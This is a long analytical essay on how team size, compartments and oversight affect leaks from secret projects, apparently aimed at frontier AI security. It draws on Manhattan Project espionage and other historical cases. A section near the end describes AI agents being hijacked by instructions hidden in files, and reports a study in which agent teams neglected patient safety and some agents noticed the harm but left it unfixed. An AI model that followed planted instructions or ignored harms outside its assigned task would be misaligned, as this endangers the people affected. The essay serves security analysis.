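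In the third row the small team has no advantage, because each member is twenty times as likely to leak. Some increase is plausible, since a foreign intelligence service can study each of fifty people closely, and each probably knows more than a member of a large team would, which makes a bribe better value. But twentyfold is a large increase. If the risk per person only tripled, to 0.3%, the fifty would have a 14% chance of a leak in a year, still far below 63%.

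The five-year column matters because people judge these risks by what happens on an ordinary day. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, told Stanford News (2017) that insider incidents are improbable from day to day but highly probable over time. For algorithmic insights, n also grows with turnover, because people who leave take their knowledge with them. If a team of fifty replaces ten members a year, a hundred people will have known its methods after five years. Turnover is less of a problem for weights, since a company can cut off a leaver's access.

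### Estimating p from secrets that came out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known attempt to estimate p. He wanted to show that a conspiracy to fake the moon landings or hide a cure for cancer would have been exposed long ago. He treated the result of the leak formula as a yearly failure rate, φ, and calculated the chance of exposure within t years as 1 − e^(−φt).

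He estimated p from three real secrets by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
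| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even with the lowest of these figures, Grimes calculated that a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

The estimates of p are much less reliable than that result makes them look. The 30,000 people in the PRISM row are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew, p was about a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts because they lower p, which is cautious when arguing that a conspiracy would fail but understates the risk of a leak from a secret project. Grimes also acknowledged that the sample can't include secrets that never came out, which biases p upwards.

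In comments on the journal's website, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could get a general value of p from three cases when one case's value was more than fifty times the others. The economist Richard Tol also thought there were too few cases to support any conclusion. The editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the gap between the estimates matters a great deal to anyone planning a project. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% over ten years, a project could include 1,257 people under Grimes's lowest p but only about 21 under his highest.

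In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), found an error in Grimes's curves for conspiracies whose members gradually die. The curves showed the chance that the secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Jones compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had multiplied the final year's failure rate by the number of years instead of adding up the changing rate year by year. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this without changing the main results, because those assumed a constant number of conspirators.

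The correction did not fix another problem. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1 however many people are involved, so a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would still need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the formula but counted time in weeks instead of years, which reduced the minimum to three weeks. The first paper therefore estimates that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cancer cure for just over three years, while the second estimates that 887,000 could hide a plot about vaccines for 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the unit of time. The problem disappears when n times p is small, so it hardly affects a team of fifty.

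### Millions of clearance holders and few leaks

A rough estimate based on US security clearances gives a much lower figure. About five million Americans held clearances around the time of Snowden's leak, and perhaps ten or twenty clearance holders had leaked secrets on principle over the previous two decades. If the number of clearances was steady, that is at most twenty leaks in 100 million person-years, or one for every five million. This rate is a twentieth of Grimes's lowest estimate. It would give a project with 1,000 people a 0.02% chance of a leak in a year, too low for team size to be a concern.

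The count leaves out most of the people a frontier AI project fears: spies, thieves, careless employees, and anonymous leakers who were never caught. Organisations also hide their cases. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford, Sagan said that they rarely discuss their insider cases even among themselves. When he and Matthew Bunn spoke at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, few of the staff knew about its past cases.

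The figure of five million clearance holders is also misleading, because many of them rarely handle anything that a newspaper or a foreign government would want. The leak rate among those who do must be higher. Sagan pointed out that the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA have each had at least one very damaging insider. The clearance argument shows that most people keep most secrets, but not that an organisation holding something valuable will avoid the exceptions.

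Together, these estimates leave p uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, so the formula is unsuitable for predicting a date. It is still useful for comparing two ways of organising the same project, because the same unknown p applies to both.

### When people's risks are linked

Colleagues are exposed to the same scandals, pay disputes and bad managers, so their risks of leaking can rise together. Suppose each person's yearly risk is 0.01% in nine years out of ten, but 0.91% in the tenth, when the leadership does something that appals the staff. The average is still 0.1%, but leaks are concentrated in the bad years. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 19%, compared with 63% if the risk were 0.1% every year. With fifty people, it is 4% rather than 5%. The formula therefore overstates the risk for a large team with shared grievances, as long as one leak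 is as bad as several. But in a bad year the large company should expect about nine leakers, which might overwhelm its investigators.

People also recruit one another. Friends or relatives brought in a large share of recently recruited American spies, and they can do the same within a workplace. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after her government's assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, and officials posted extra guards at her residence. She refused to remove the Sikhs among her guards because she thought doing so would contradict her claim to be secular. Two of them, Beant Singh, a long-standing favourite of hers, and Satwant Singh, a new addition, shot her when they were alone with her. Sagan told the CISAC audience that the two were cousins and had arranged to serve together.

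The formula fails in a different way for a deliberate attacker, who chooses people to approach instead of waiting for chance. If a foreign service can approach only ten employees, and each approach has a 2% chance of working, it has an 18% chance of recruiting somebody, whether the project has fifty people or a thousand. A bigger team lets the service pick the ten with the worst debts or the most relatives within reach of its police, although a smaller team's members are easier to identify. Cutting a team from 1,000 to fifty would reduce the risk from this service only to the extent that the cut removed the easiest targets.

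How a company reduces the number of people with access also matters, because dismissals can provoke sabotage. A project avoids this if it starts small or only withdraws access that people never used. Sacking 950 people to improve security would probably increase the risk of sabotage over the following year.

### Colleagues who notice

Additional people can also reduce the risk, because a colleague may notice somebody copying files at midnight. If a thief has ten close colleagues, and each has a 5% chance of spotting the thief and getting him stopped in time, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For the project with 1,000 people and a yearly risk of 0.1% each, this lowers the chance of a successful theft from 63% to 45%. For the project with fifty people, it lowers the chance from 5% to 3%.

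Detection by colleagues helps both small and large projects, because it depends on how many people work near the thief, and that number doesn't grow much with the size of the company. An engineer may work closely with ten people whether the firm employs 50 or 5,000. Detection by colleagues is therefore an argument against tiny teams, or against letting anyone work alone, but a weak argument for very large teams.

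A larger organisation has more people who might notice a worrying colleague, but it can also more easily transfer that person instead of resolving the problem. Amy Zegart, who studied Nidal Hasan's attack on Fort Hood, told the same panel that some of his fellow officers had reported him beforehand and that two had called him a ticking time bomb. One officer told her that managers spend half their time on the 3% of people who shouldn't be there. The army dealt with Hasan by transferring him.

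### The two-person rule

The two-person rule formalizes this informal watching by requiring two people to carry out or approve a sensitive action together, such as opening a vault or copying a file of model weights. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that American forces routinely apply the rule to nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people. The NSA adopted the two-person rule for some of its administrators after Snowden's leak.

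If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal in a given year, the chance that both members of a given pair are disloyal is one in a million. The risk across a whole company depends on how the pairs are chosen. Among 1,000 people, there is about a 26% chance that at least two are disloyal. If managers sort the staff into 500 random pairs, the chance that both members of any pair are disloyal is only about 0.05%. If disloyal people can find each other and choose to work together, as Indira Gandhi's guards did, the chance is again near 26%. Managers should therefore choose the pairs and change them often.

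The ability to apply a two-person rule is the clearest security advantage of having more people. Bunn points out that a small group may not have enough people to do so. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty around the clock takes at least nine employees on forty-hour weeks, without allowing for illness or holidays. Both people also have to understand what they are approving. If a team has only one expert on the training code, a second person's approval of a change to that code adds little security.

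The rule works best for discrete actions that clearly either happened or didn't. It can stop an employee acting alone from exporting weights, but not from remembering a training method, and coercion can defeat it, as at the Northern Bank. It also slows people down, so they work around it. An engineer who needs a second signature forty times a day will soon find a colleague who signs without looking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observed that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures, propping locked doors open with waste baskets to get on with their jobs.

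### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He thought officials were treating guards like the spare parts engineers add to keep a system working when one part fails. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

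Some failures also disable the backups. Sagan used the example of aircraft engines. An extra engine may keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing and the plane can fly on one, a plane with one engine has a 10% chance of crashing. A second engine lowers this to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5%, which is worse than having one. The 10% failure rate is much too high, but it makes the effect easy to see. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

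Adding a guard can increase the risk if he works for the other side, because he has keys and perhaps a gun, and he knows the patrol times. Guards committed a large share of the insider thefts in data that Bunn and Sagan later cited, and Satwant Singh, who helped assassinate Indira Gandhi, was one of her extra guards. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a security engineer who can read everyone's logs or switch them off.

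The second problem Sagan identified was shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the work. Norman's example was NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than a hundred people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. This is only a guess, since nobody repeated the review with a smaller group, but it is a reason to doubt that reviews improve in proportion to the number of reviewers.

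The third problem was overconfidence. People who believe they have a backup take more risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket, the second in case the first leaked. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the first ring. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had favoured a delay, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold then stiffened along with the first.

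Bunn agreed that Sagan had found real effects but doubted that they were strong enough to make extra guards useless. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn tried gentler assumptions, in which each new guard reduces his colleagues' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard does his job, the chances of stopping it are:

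| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15% | Each new guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

It's hard to believe that six guards would all be completely useless, and Bunn argued that experienced managers wouldn't employ so many if the first column were right. But he admitted that no public data could show which curve was correct. He suggested testing this in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with a kind of laser tag.

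He also thought some effects favour larger forces. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while those who expect to win will fight. One traitor among five guards could be fatal against three attackers, but one among twenty probably wouldn't be. The point about traitors is less useful to an AI company than to a power plant, because a traitor can copy model weights by avoiding his colleagues rather than having to beat them in a gunfight.

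Bunn added reasons for worry that Sagan had missed, and they apply well to fast-growing companies. An employer adding guards in a hurry makes its existing guards work overtime, checks new ones less carefully and trains them for less time. There was some evidence that this happened at American nuclear plants after 2001.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to study Sagan's three problems when managers respond to poor security by hiring more guards. With disloyal guards, security rose at first and then fell. Shirking wasted money and made the disloyalty problem worse, while overconfidence alone did not cause a reversal. The result follows largely from the model's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, which makes it ever easier for infiltrators to get in. The simulation therefore can't show whether Sagan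 was right about real guards, but it suggests that a project that doubles its staff should at least double the effort it puts into vetting and supervising them.

### One large project or several

Some people want Western governments to merge the leading AI projects into one, partly to improve security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effect on security unclear. Part of the attack surface grows with the number of projects, since each has its own network, access controls and perhaps its own models to protect. A merged project would need only one set, and could get better government help and a larger security budget. But another part grows with the total number of people and buildings, and a merged project might have more of both than the separate projects combined.

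Merging AI projects reduces the number of people with access to the weights only if someone insists on limiting it. If three companies have similar models and each gives 300 people access, a thief needs only one of the models, so n in the leak formula is 900. At 0.1% per person, the yearly chance of a leak is 59%. If a merged project trains one model and gives 300 people access, the chance falls to 26%. If government funding expands the project and 2,000 people have access, the chance rises to 86%.

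A single project would also be a more valuable target, so Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and possibly to attract them earlier, before its defences are ready. An earlier theft might do less harm because the stolen model would be weaker. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal but attackers would try harder, and it doesn't know which effect is larger. Its best guess is that a merger would do more to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have even more reason to try. A merger isn't the only way to get strict security, since governments can also impose it on separate companies.

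### AI agents as members of the team

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, such as writing code or running experiments. If agents do most of a project's work, far fewer people need access to it. A project that once gave 1,000 people access might manage with 50, which would move it from the second row of the first table to the first row.

It could also fall in the third row. Each of the fifty would direct agents doing the work of many colleagues, so an outsider who recruited one of them or took over one of their accounts would gain much more than before. The agents can be insiders too. Someone can trick them with instructions hidden in a file, and a model with bad aims might misuse what it can reach. The formula is a poor guide here because copies of one model are far from independent. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on a thousand others.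 For the same reason, a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first under a two-person rule.

More agents don't necessarily make a team more careful, either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

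Teams of agents usually made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with two slightly older models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the same model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

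The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which Sagan calls shirking. They had a model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. The three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Some agents noticed the harm but did not try to fix it because it was outside their assigned module.

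Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. Human teams may well need the same thing, since an alarm sent to a whole security department can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

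These experiments involved negligence, not theft, and no agent was trying to do harm. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only two sizes, one agent and nine, and in the basic teams the programmers couldn't talk to one another. The negligence may therefore have come less from the number of agents than from how narrowly the manager divided the work.

Their remedy also has a security drawback. The safety lead had permission to change any file, which makes it the kind of member an attacker would most want to control. When the programmers instead had to report their concerns to the manager, which could read files but not edit them, the teams on the sepsis task still did worse than a single agent.

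## Large secret programmes: the Manhattan Project and others

The Manhattan Project is the usual counterexample to the claim, often made by people who favour small teams, that large teams can't keep secrets. It employed hundreds of thousands of people, yet the atomic bomb still surprised almost everyone when it destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Stalin already knew about the project because his spies had been reporting on it since 1941. A programme can evidently keep a secret from some people and lose it to others, so it makes more sense to ask how many people knew, what leaked, to whom and after how long.

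### Half a million people, most of them in the dark

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944, but roughly 17% left in an average month, so many more people worked on it in total. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used hiring records to estimate that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and didn't know what the plants were for. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand contract staff.

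President Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in March 1942. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials took this to mean hiding even the existence of a secret project. Staff could have only the information they needed for their own jobs. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that no supplier could guess their purpose. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes eleven branch intelligence offices and agents who posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers.

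Despite its secrecy, the Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone who shouldn't have had it, according to the project's own history, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one for every 300 people who worked there. Most were careless remarks, and few gave much away, because most workers knew little. In 1943 investigators looked into Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

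### Hidden from Germany and most of Congress

No German or Japanese spy got inside the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US Department of Energy. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that someone was building a bomb, but learned nothing more. Germany tried to set up a large spy network in the United States, but the Americans quickly caught most of its agents.

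The project was also lucky. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a guarded "mystery city". He named Los Alamos and its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions and a rumour about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. According to Wellerstein's *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. If German intelligence saw the article, it seems to have done nothing about it.

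Experts could deduce more about the Manhattan Project than journalists could. Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what was going on.

Groves also wanted to keep the project secret from Congress, which could have cut off its money. In 1944 congressional leaders hid $800 million for the bomb under the phrase "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what it was for (Statecraft, *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*). Even this group seems to have leaked. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, saw one of the members looking guilty beside a reporter and told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write the story, and the reporter didn't write it.

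By 1945 this secret was getting harder to keep. Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, warned that members of Congress were growing impatient over the project's size and cost, and because they could not find out anything officially. Albert Engel, a congressman who looked for waste in military spending, threatened to attack the budget and air the rumours in public. Officials eventually let him and a few colleagues visit Oak Ridge. The project's size therefore made it harder to hide, but mainly because people noticed the money and the buildings, which is different from learning how to make a bomb.

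### What reached Moscow

Soviet intelligence heard about British and American plans for a bomb in September 1941, nearly a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw the early discussions. Very few people knew about those discussions, so the first serious leak came from a small group.

Secrecy itself was another clue. In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on uranium fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American publications on the subject had stopped, and he wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942.

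*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project might teach AI developers, estimates that spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plant designs and methods for separating uranium. One spy, Alan Nunn May, also supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235.

The most valuable secret was the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, each gave it to the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. The second account helped persuade the Soviet scientists that the first wasn't American disinformation. They wanted that assurance because they thought they might be executed if their first test failed. The bomb they tested in August 1949 was a copy of the American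 one.

The figure of 0.1% is a very loose upper limit. It would allow for 500 spies, while historians have named only a dozen or so. The spies were also unevenly spread. Los Alamos had at least four: Fuchs, Hall, the army machinist David Greenglass, and Oscar Seborer, whom historians publicly identified only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*). If a few thousand people worked there, including soldiers, about one in a thousand was a spy. That is dozens of times the rate for the whole project, and it is the better rate for the leak formula, which depends on how many people have access.

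### Why Fuchs and Hall spied

Fuchs was a German Communist who fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He began working on the British bomb project and offered his help to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In his confession he said that his father had taught him to follow his conscience, but that as a party activist he had come to put party discipline first. He described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate parts of his mind, which he called "a controlled schizophrenia". His colleagues at Los Alamos suspected nothing. He later took some money from the Soviet Union, but told his courier he did so to prove his loyalty.

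Hall was also a Communist. He finished Harvard at 18 and approached the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was 19. As an old man, he said he had wanted to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein, in *Why spy?* (2015), is wary of this explanation and suspects that ego had a lot to do with it. But Soviet intelligence recorded Hall giving a similar reason at the time, that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Ego may still have persuaded him that the decision was his to make.

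Both men volunteered, as most later American spies did. Checks for debt or greed would have missed them, but questions about their politics could have revealed the risk.

### Why nobody caught them in time

Wartime security officers caught some spies. In 1943 they identified several people who were passing on information from the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, had them dismissed and, where possible, drafted them into the army. The following year a laboratory in Chicago also dismissed several suspects. But security officers caught nobody at Los Alamos, even though they read mail and listened to phone calls there. Fuchs came under suspicion only in 1949, after American codebreakers deciphered Soviet cables, and he confessed the next January. Hall admitted nothing, and the American government did not prosecute him because it didn't want to reveal its codebreaking in court.

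One reason was that the project needed people with scarce skills, many of whom were on the left. Groves wrote that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". In 1943 he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance, although a counterintelligence officer had reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. This was probably the right decision, since Oppenheimer ran the laboratory very well and nobody has shown that he spied. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs and Hall would have excluded him too. Fuchs also came with a British team, so the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe.

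*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also blames the division of counterintelligence between the FBI and the army, which didn't get on. This probably mattered less. Groves took over the army's share of the work around the start of 1944, before Hall began spying or Fuchs reached Los Alamos. The FBI also helped to uncover the spies at Berkeley and Chicago.

A better explanation is that the security staff spent most of their effort on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty, as Groves told Congress after the war. He had an interest in lowering expectations by then, but the case counts are consistent with his account. There were 1,500 leak cases and about a hundred suspected cases of espionage. Looking for leaks tends to turn up people who talk too much, but Fuchs was quiet and hardworking, and he had a legitimate reason to know nearly everything he passed on.

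Better security might have caught one of the spies in the Manhattan Project, but probably not all of them. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet intelligence out, given how many educated people sympathised with communism and how many agents the Soviet Union already had in America.

### How much time the spies saved

The historian David Holloway estimated that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. OSTI estimates that the delay would have been at least 12 to 18 months. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's estimate more loosely, as a delay of months or even years. These are informed guesses that can't be tested.

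Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spies saved any time. The Soviet Union didn't trust the stolen intelligence. Only Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw it, saw all of it, and they had separate teams check it (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, 2011). When Moscow received a British report in 1941 explaining that a bomb was feasible, Beria suspected a trap and nothing happened for months. Gordin concedes that the stolen material spared the Soviet scientists a lot of uncertainty.

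The design was also only a small part of the work. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get enough uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which reportedly saved a year in building the first reactor. That lucky find may have helped the project nearly as much as years of spying did.

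Gordin's doubt seems too strong. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and the spies also revealed what wouldn't work. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Fuchs and Hall reported that this method would fizzle with plutonium, which the Soviet Union could make more easily than enriched uranium. Spying plausibly saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

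Even that could have mattered a lot. Stalin had refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared America would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans.

### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a technical history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had started work on it in 1944. Scientists wanted to publish it so that citizens could make informed decisions about atomic energy. Groves supported publication because he feared that the half a million people who had worked on the bomb would gradually give everything away unless they knew exactly what was still secret. Anyone could now discuss what was in the report, but nothing else (Wellerstein, *The Smyth Report*, 2017). The British were reluctant to publish, and President Truman made the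 final decision.

The editors allowed only material that was already public, fairly obvious or of no real use in producing bombs. For example, they left out how Oak Ridge made the barriers that filtered uranium gas. They also left out that xenon, a by-product of the reaction, absorbed so many neutrons that it nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford.

The report helped the Soviet Union anyway. It showed how big the effort had to be and which methods were worth trying. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. They could not have used the spies' reports that way without risking their sources. Gordin therefore thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong. Groves had guarded the technical details, but his critics understood that a general outline of the work would also save a rival time.

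Smyth defended his report in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), arguing that Hiroshima had already made "the great disclosure", that an atomic bomb was possible. He added that America had published nothing official about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had quickly built one. Fuchs had also passed on early work on the hydrogen bomb, which weakens that example. But Smyth was probably right that public debate about civilian control would have been much poorer without the report. Publishing it also seems, at least in Smyth's view, to have given officials a clear line to defend, as Groves intended.

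### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park was the centre of British codebreaking during the Second World War. About 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations by early 1945, most of them women. They read large numbers of German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. A single well-informed traitor could have done enormous damage, because Germany could have stopped much of this codebreaking by changing its machines and procedures.

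Germany never found out that the British were reading Enigma messages. Its navy investigated more than once whether Enigma had been broken and decided that it was secure. The British also took care to hide their source when they used what they learned. Before attacking a convoy they had located from its messages, for example, they often sent an aircraft for the enemy to see, so that the Germans would think it had found the convoy.

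The Soviet Union did find out. Cairncross moved to Bletchley in 1942 and spent about a year smuggling decrypted German messages to his Soviet handler. Some of the messages reportedly helped the Red Army prepare for the battle of Kursk. The Soviets had their own reasons not to tell Germany, so the leak did little harm to the war effort.

The public heard almost nothing about the codebreaking at Bletchley Park until 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it with official permission. Books in Poland and France had already revealed part of the story. Thousands of former staff had kept quiet for nearly thirty years, some without telling their husbands or wives. They faced prosecution if they talked and had little to gain by it, but many also seem to have thought silence was their duty.

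### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its work on them, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. Estimates of the weapons programme's total staff range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000, depending on which military laboratories they include. Managers told many employees that the work was civilian or purely defensive.

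In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but several respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. Satellite photographs couldn't show which account was right because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

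Western governments got a detailed inside account of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed. Pasechnik and Alibek were so senior that even a much smaller programme would have included them.

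### What three programmes can show

| | Manhattan Project | Bletchley Park | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 500,000 in all | About 9,000 at the peak | Perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Most serious known leak | Bomb design and plant data | Decrypted German messages | An insider's account of the programme |
| Who received it | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Britain, then the United States |
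| First important leak abroad | 1941, before the project formally began | 1942, after about three years | 1989, after about sixteen years |
| When the public learned | 1945, by official announcement | 1974, after about 35 years | 1992, after nearly twenty years |

Large organisations can keep some secrets for years. But all three programmes lost important information to a foreign government, and each time it took only a handful of people to leak it. The number of staff doesn't predict how long the secret lasted. Bletchley was the smallest programme, yet it leaked much sooner than the Soviet one, probably because Moscow had willing helpers in Britain while the West had very few in the Soviet Union. The Soviet police state also made it dangerous to talk and hard to leave.

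Like Grimes's three secrets, these cases can't provide a general leak rate, because they leave out undiscovered programmes. They probably also leave out projects that leaked early, since those would not have become famous for secrecy. The count of spies is a minimum. It took more than seventy years to name Seborer publicly, and historians still haven't identified everyone who appears under a code name in Soviet cables.

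They also do not show how much a smaller team would have helped. If Los Alamos had employed only its most important scientists, Hall might not have been there, and Greenglass surely would not have been. But Fuchs, who worked on the theory of the bomb, might well have stayed. With Fuchs as its only source, the Soviet Union would have had one copy of the implosion design and more reason to distrust it.

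### How AI differs from bomb-making

A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which took the Soviet Union four years to obtain even in a crash programme. Similarly, stolen algorithmic insights are useless without chips. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas will matter less if AI improves mainly because developers use more chips. Stealing model weights is more like stealing a finished bomb, except that the thief can make unlimited copies.

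Documents are also much easier to steal now. The 10,000 pages that Soviet couriers carried out over several years would be perhaps 30 megabytes of text. Sending them at one megabyte per second would take half a minute, so a cap on transfer speed that protects model weights would hardly delay the theft of research notes.

Theft saved the Soviet Union two years, a modest gain for a country that was four years behind. AI developers are often less than a year apart, so theft would save less time, but it might erase the leader's whole lead. Some of the leader's knowledge would still be hard to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running.

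An AI company can't use most of Groves's methods. He could open letters, ask censors to stop a newspaper story and have suspects sent to remote army posts. He could also appeal to the war effort, and according to the project's official history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Employees of an AI company may feel no such duty, and a rival can offer them very large sums. Some also believe software should be open to everyone, and that belief could motivate a spy much as communism motivated Hall.

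AI developers face much the same shortage of talent as the Manhattan Project did in 1943. Many of the best AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, and a company might be tempted to exclude those from a rival state. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven claims that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

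## Dividing a team into compartments

A company can reduce the number of people who know each of its secrets without reducing its staff, by limiting what each employee learns. Under the usual rule, called need-to-know, people receive information only if their work requires it, however senior or trusted they are. A compartment is a set of information that only named people may see under this rule.

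### What division changes

Suppose again that a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year. If they all know everything, the chance that somebody leaks is about 63%, and any leaker can give away everything. If the company instead splits them into 20 closed groups of 50 and gives each group a twentieth of the secrets, the chance of some leak is still about 63%, because the same people work there. But each group's secrets have only about a 5% chance of leaking, and a leaker can give away only their own group's share.

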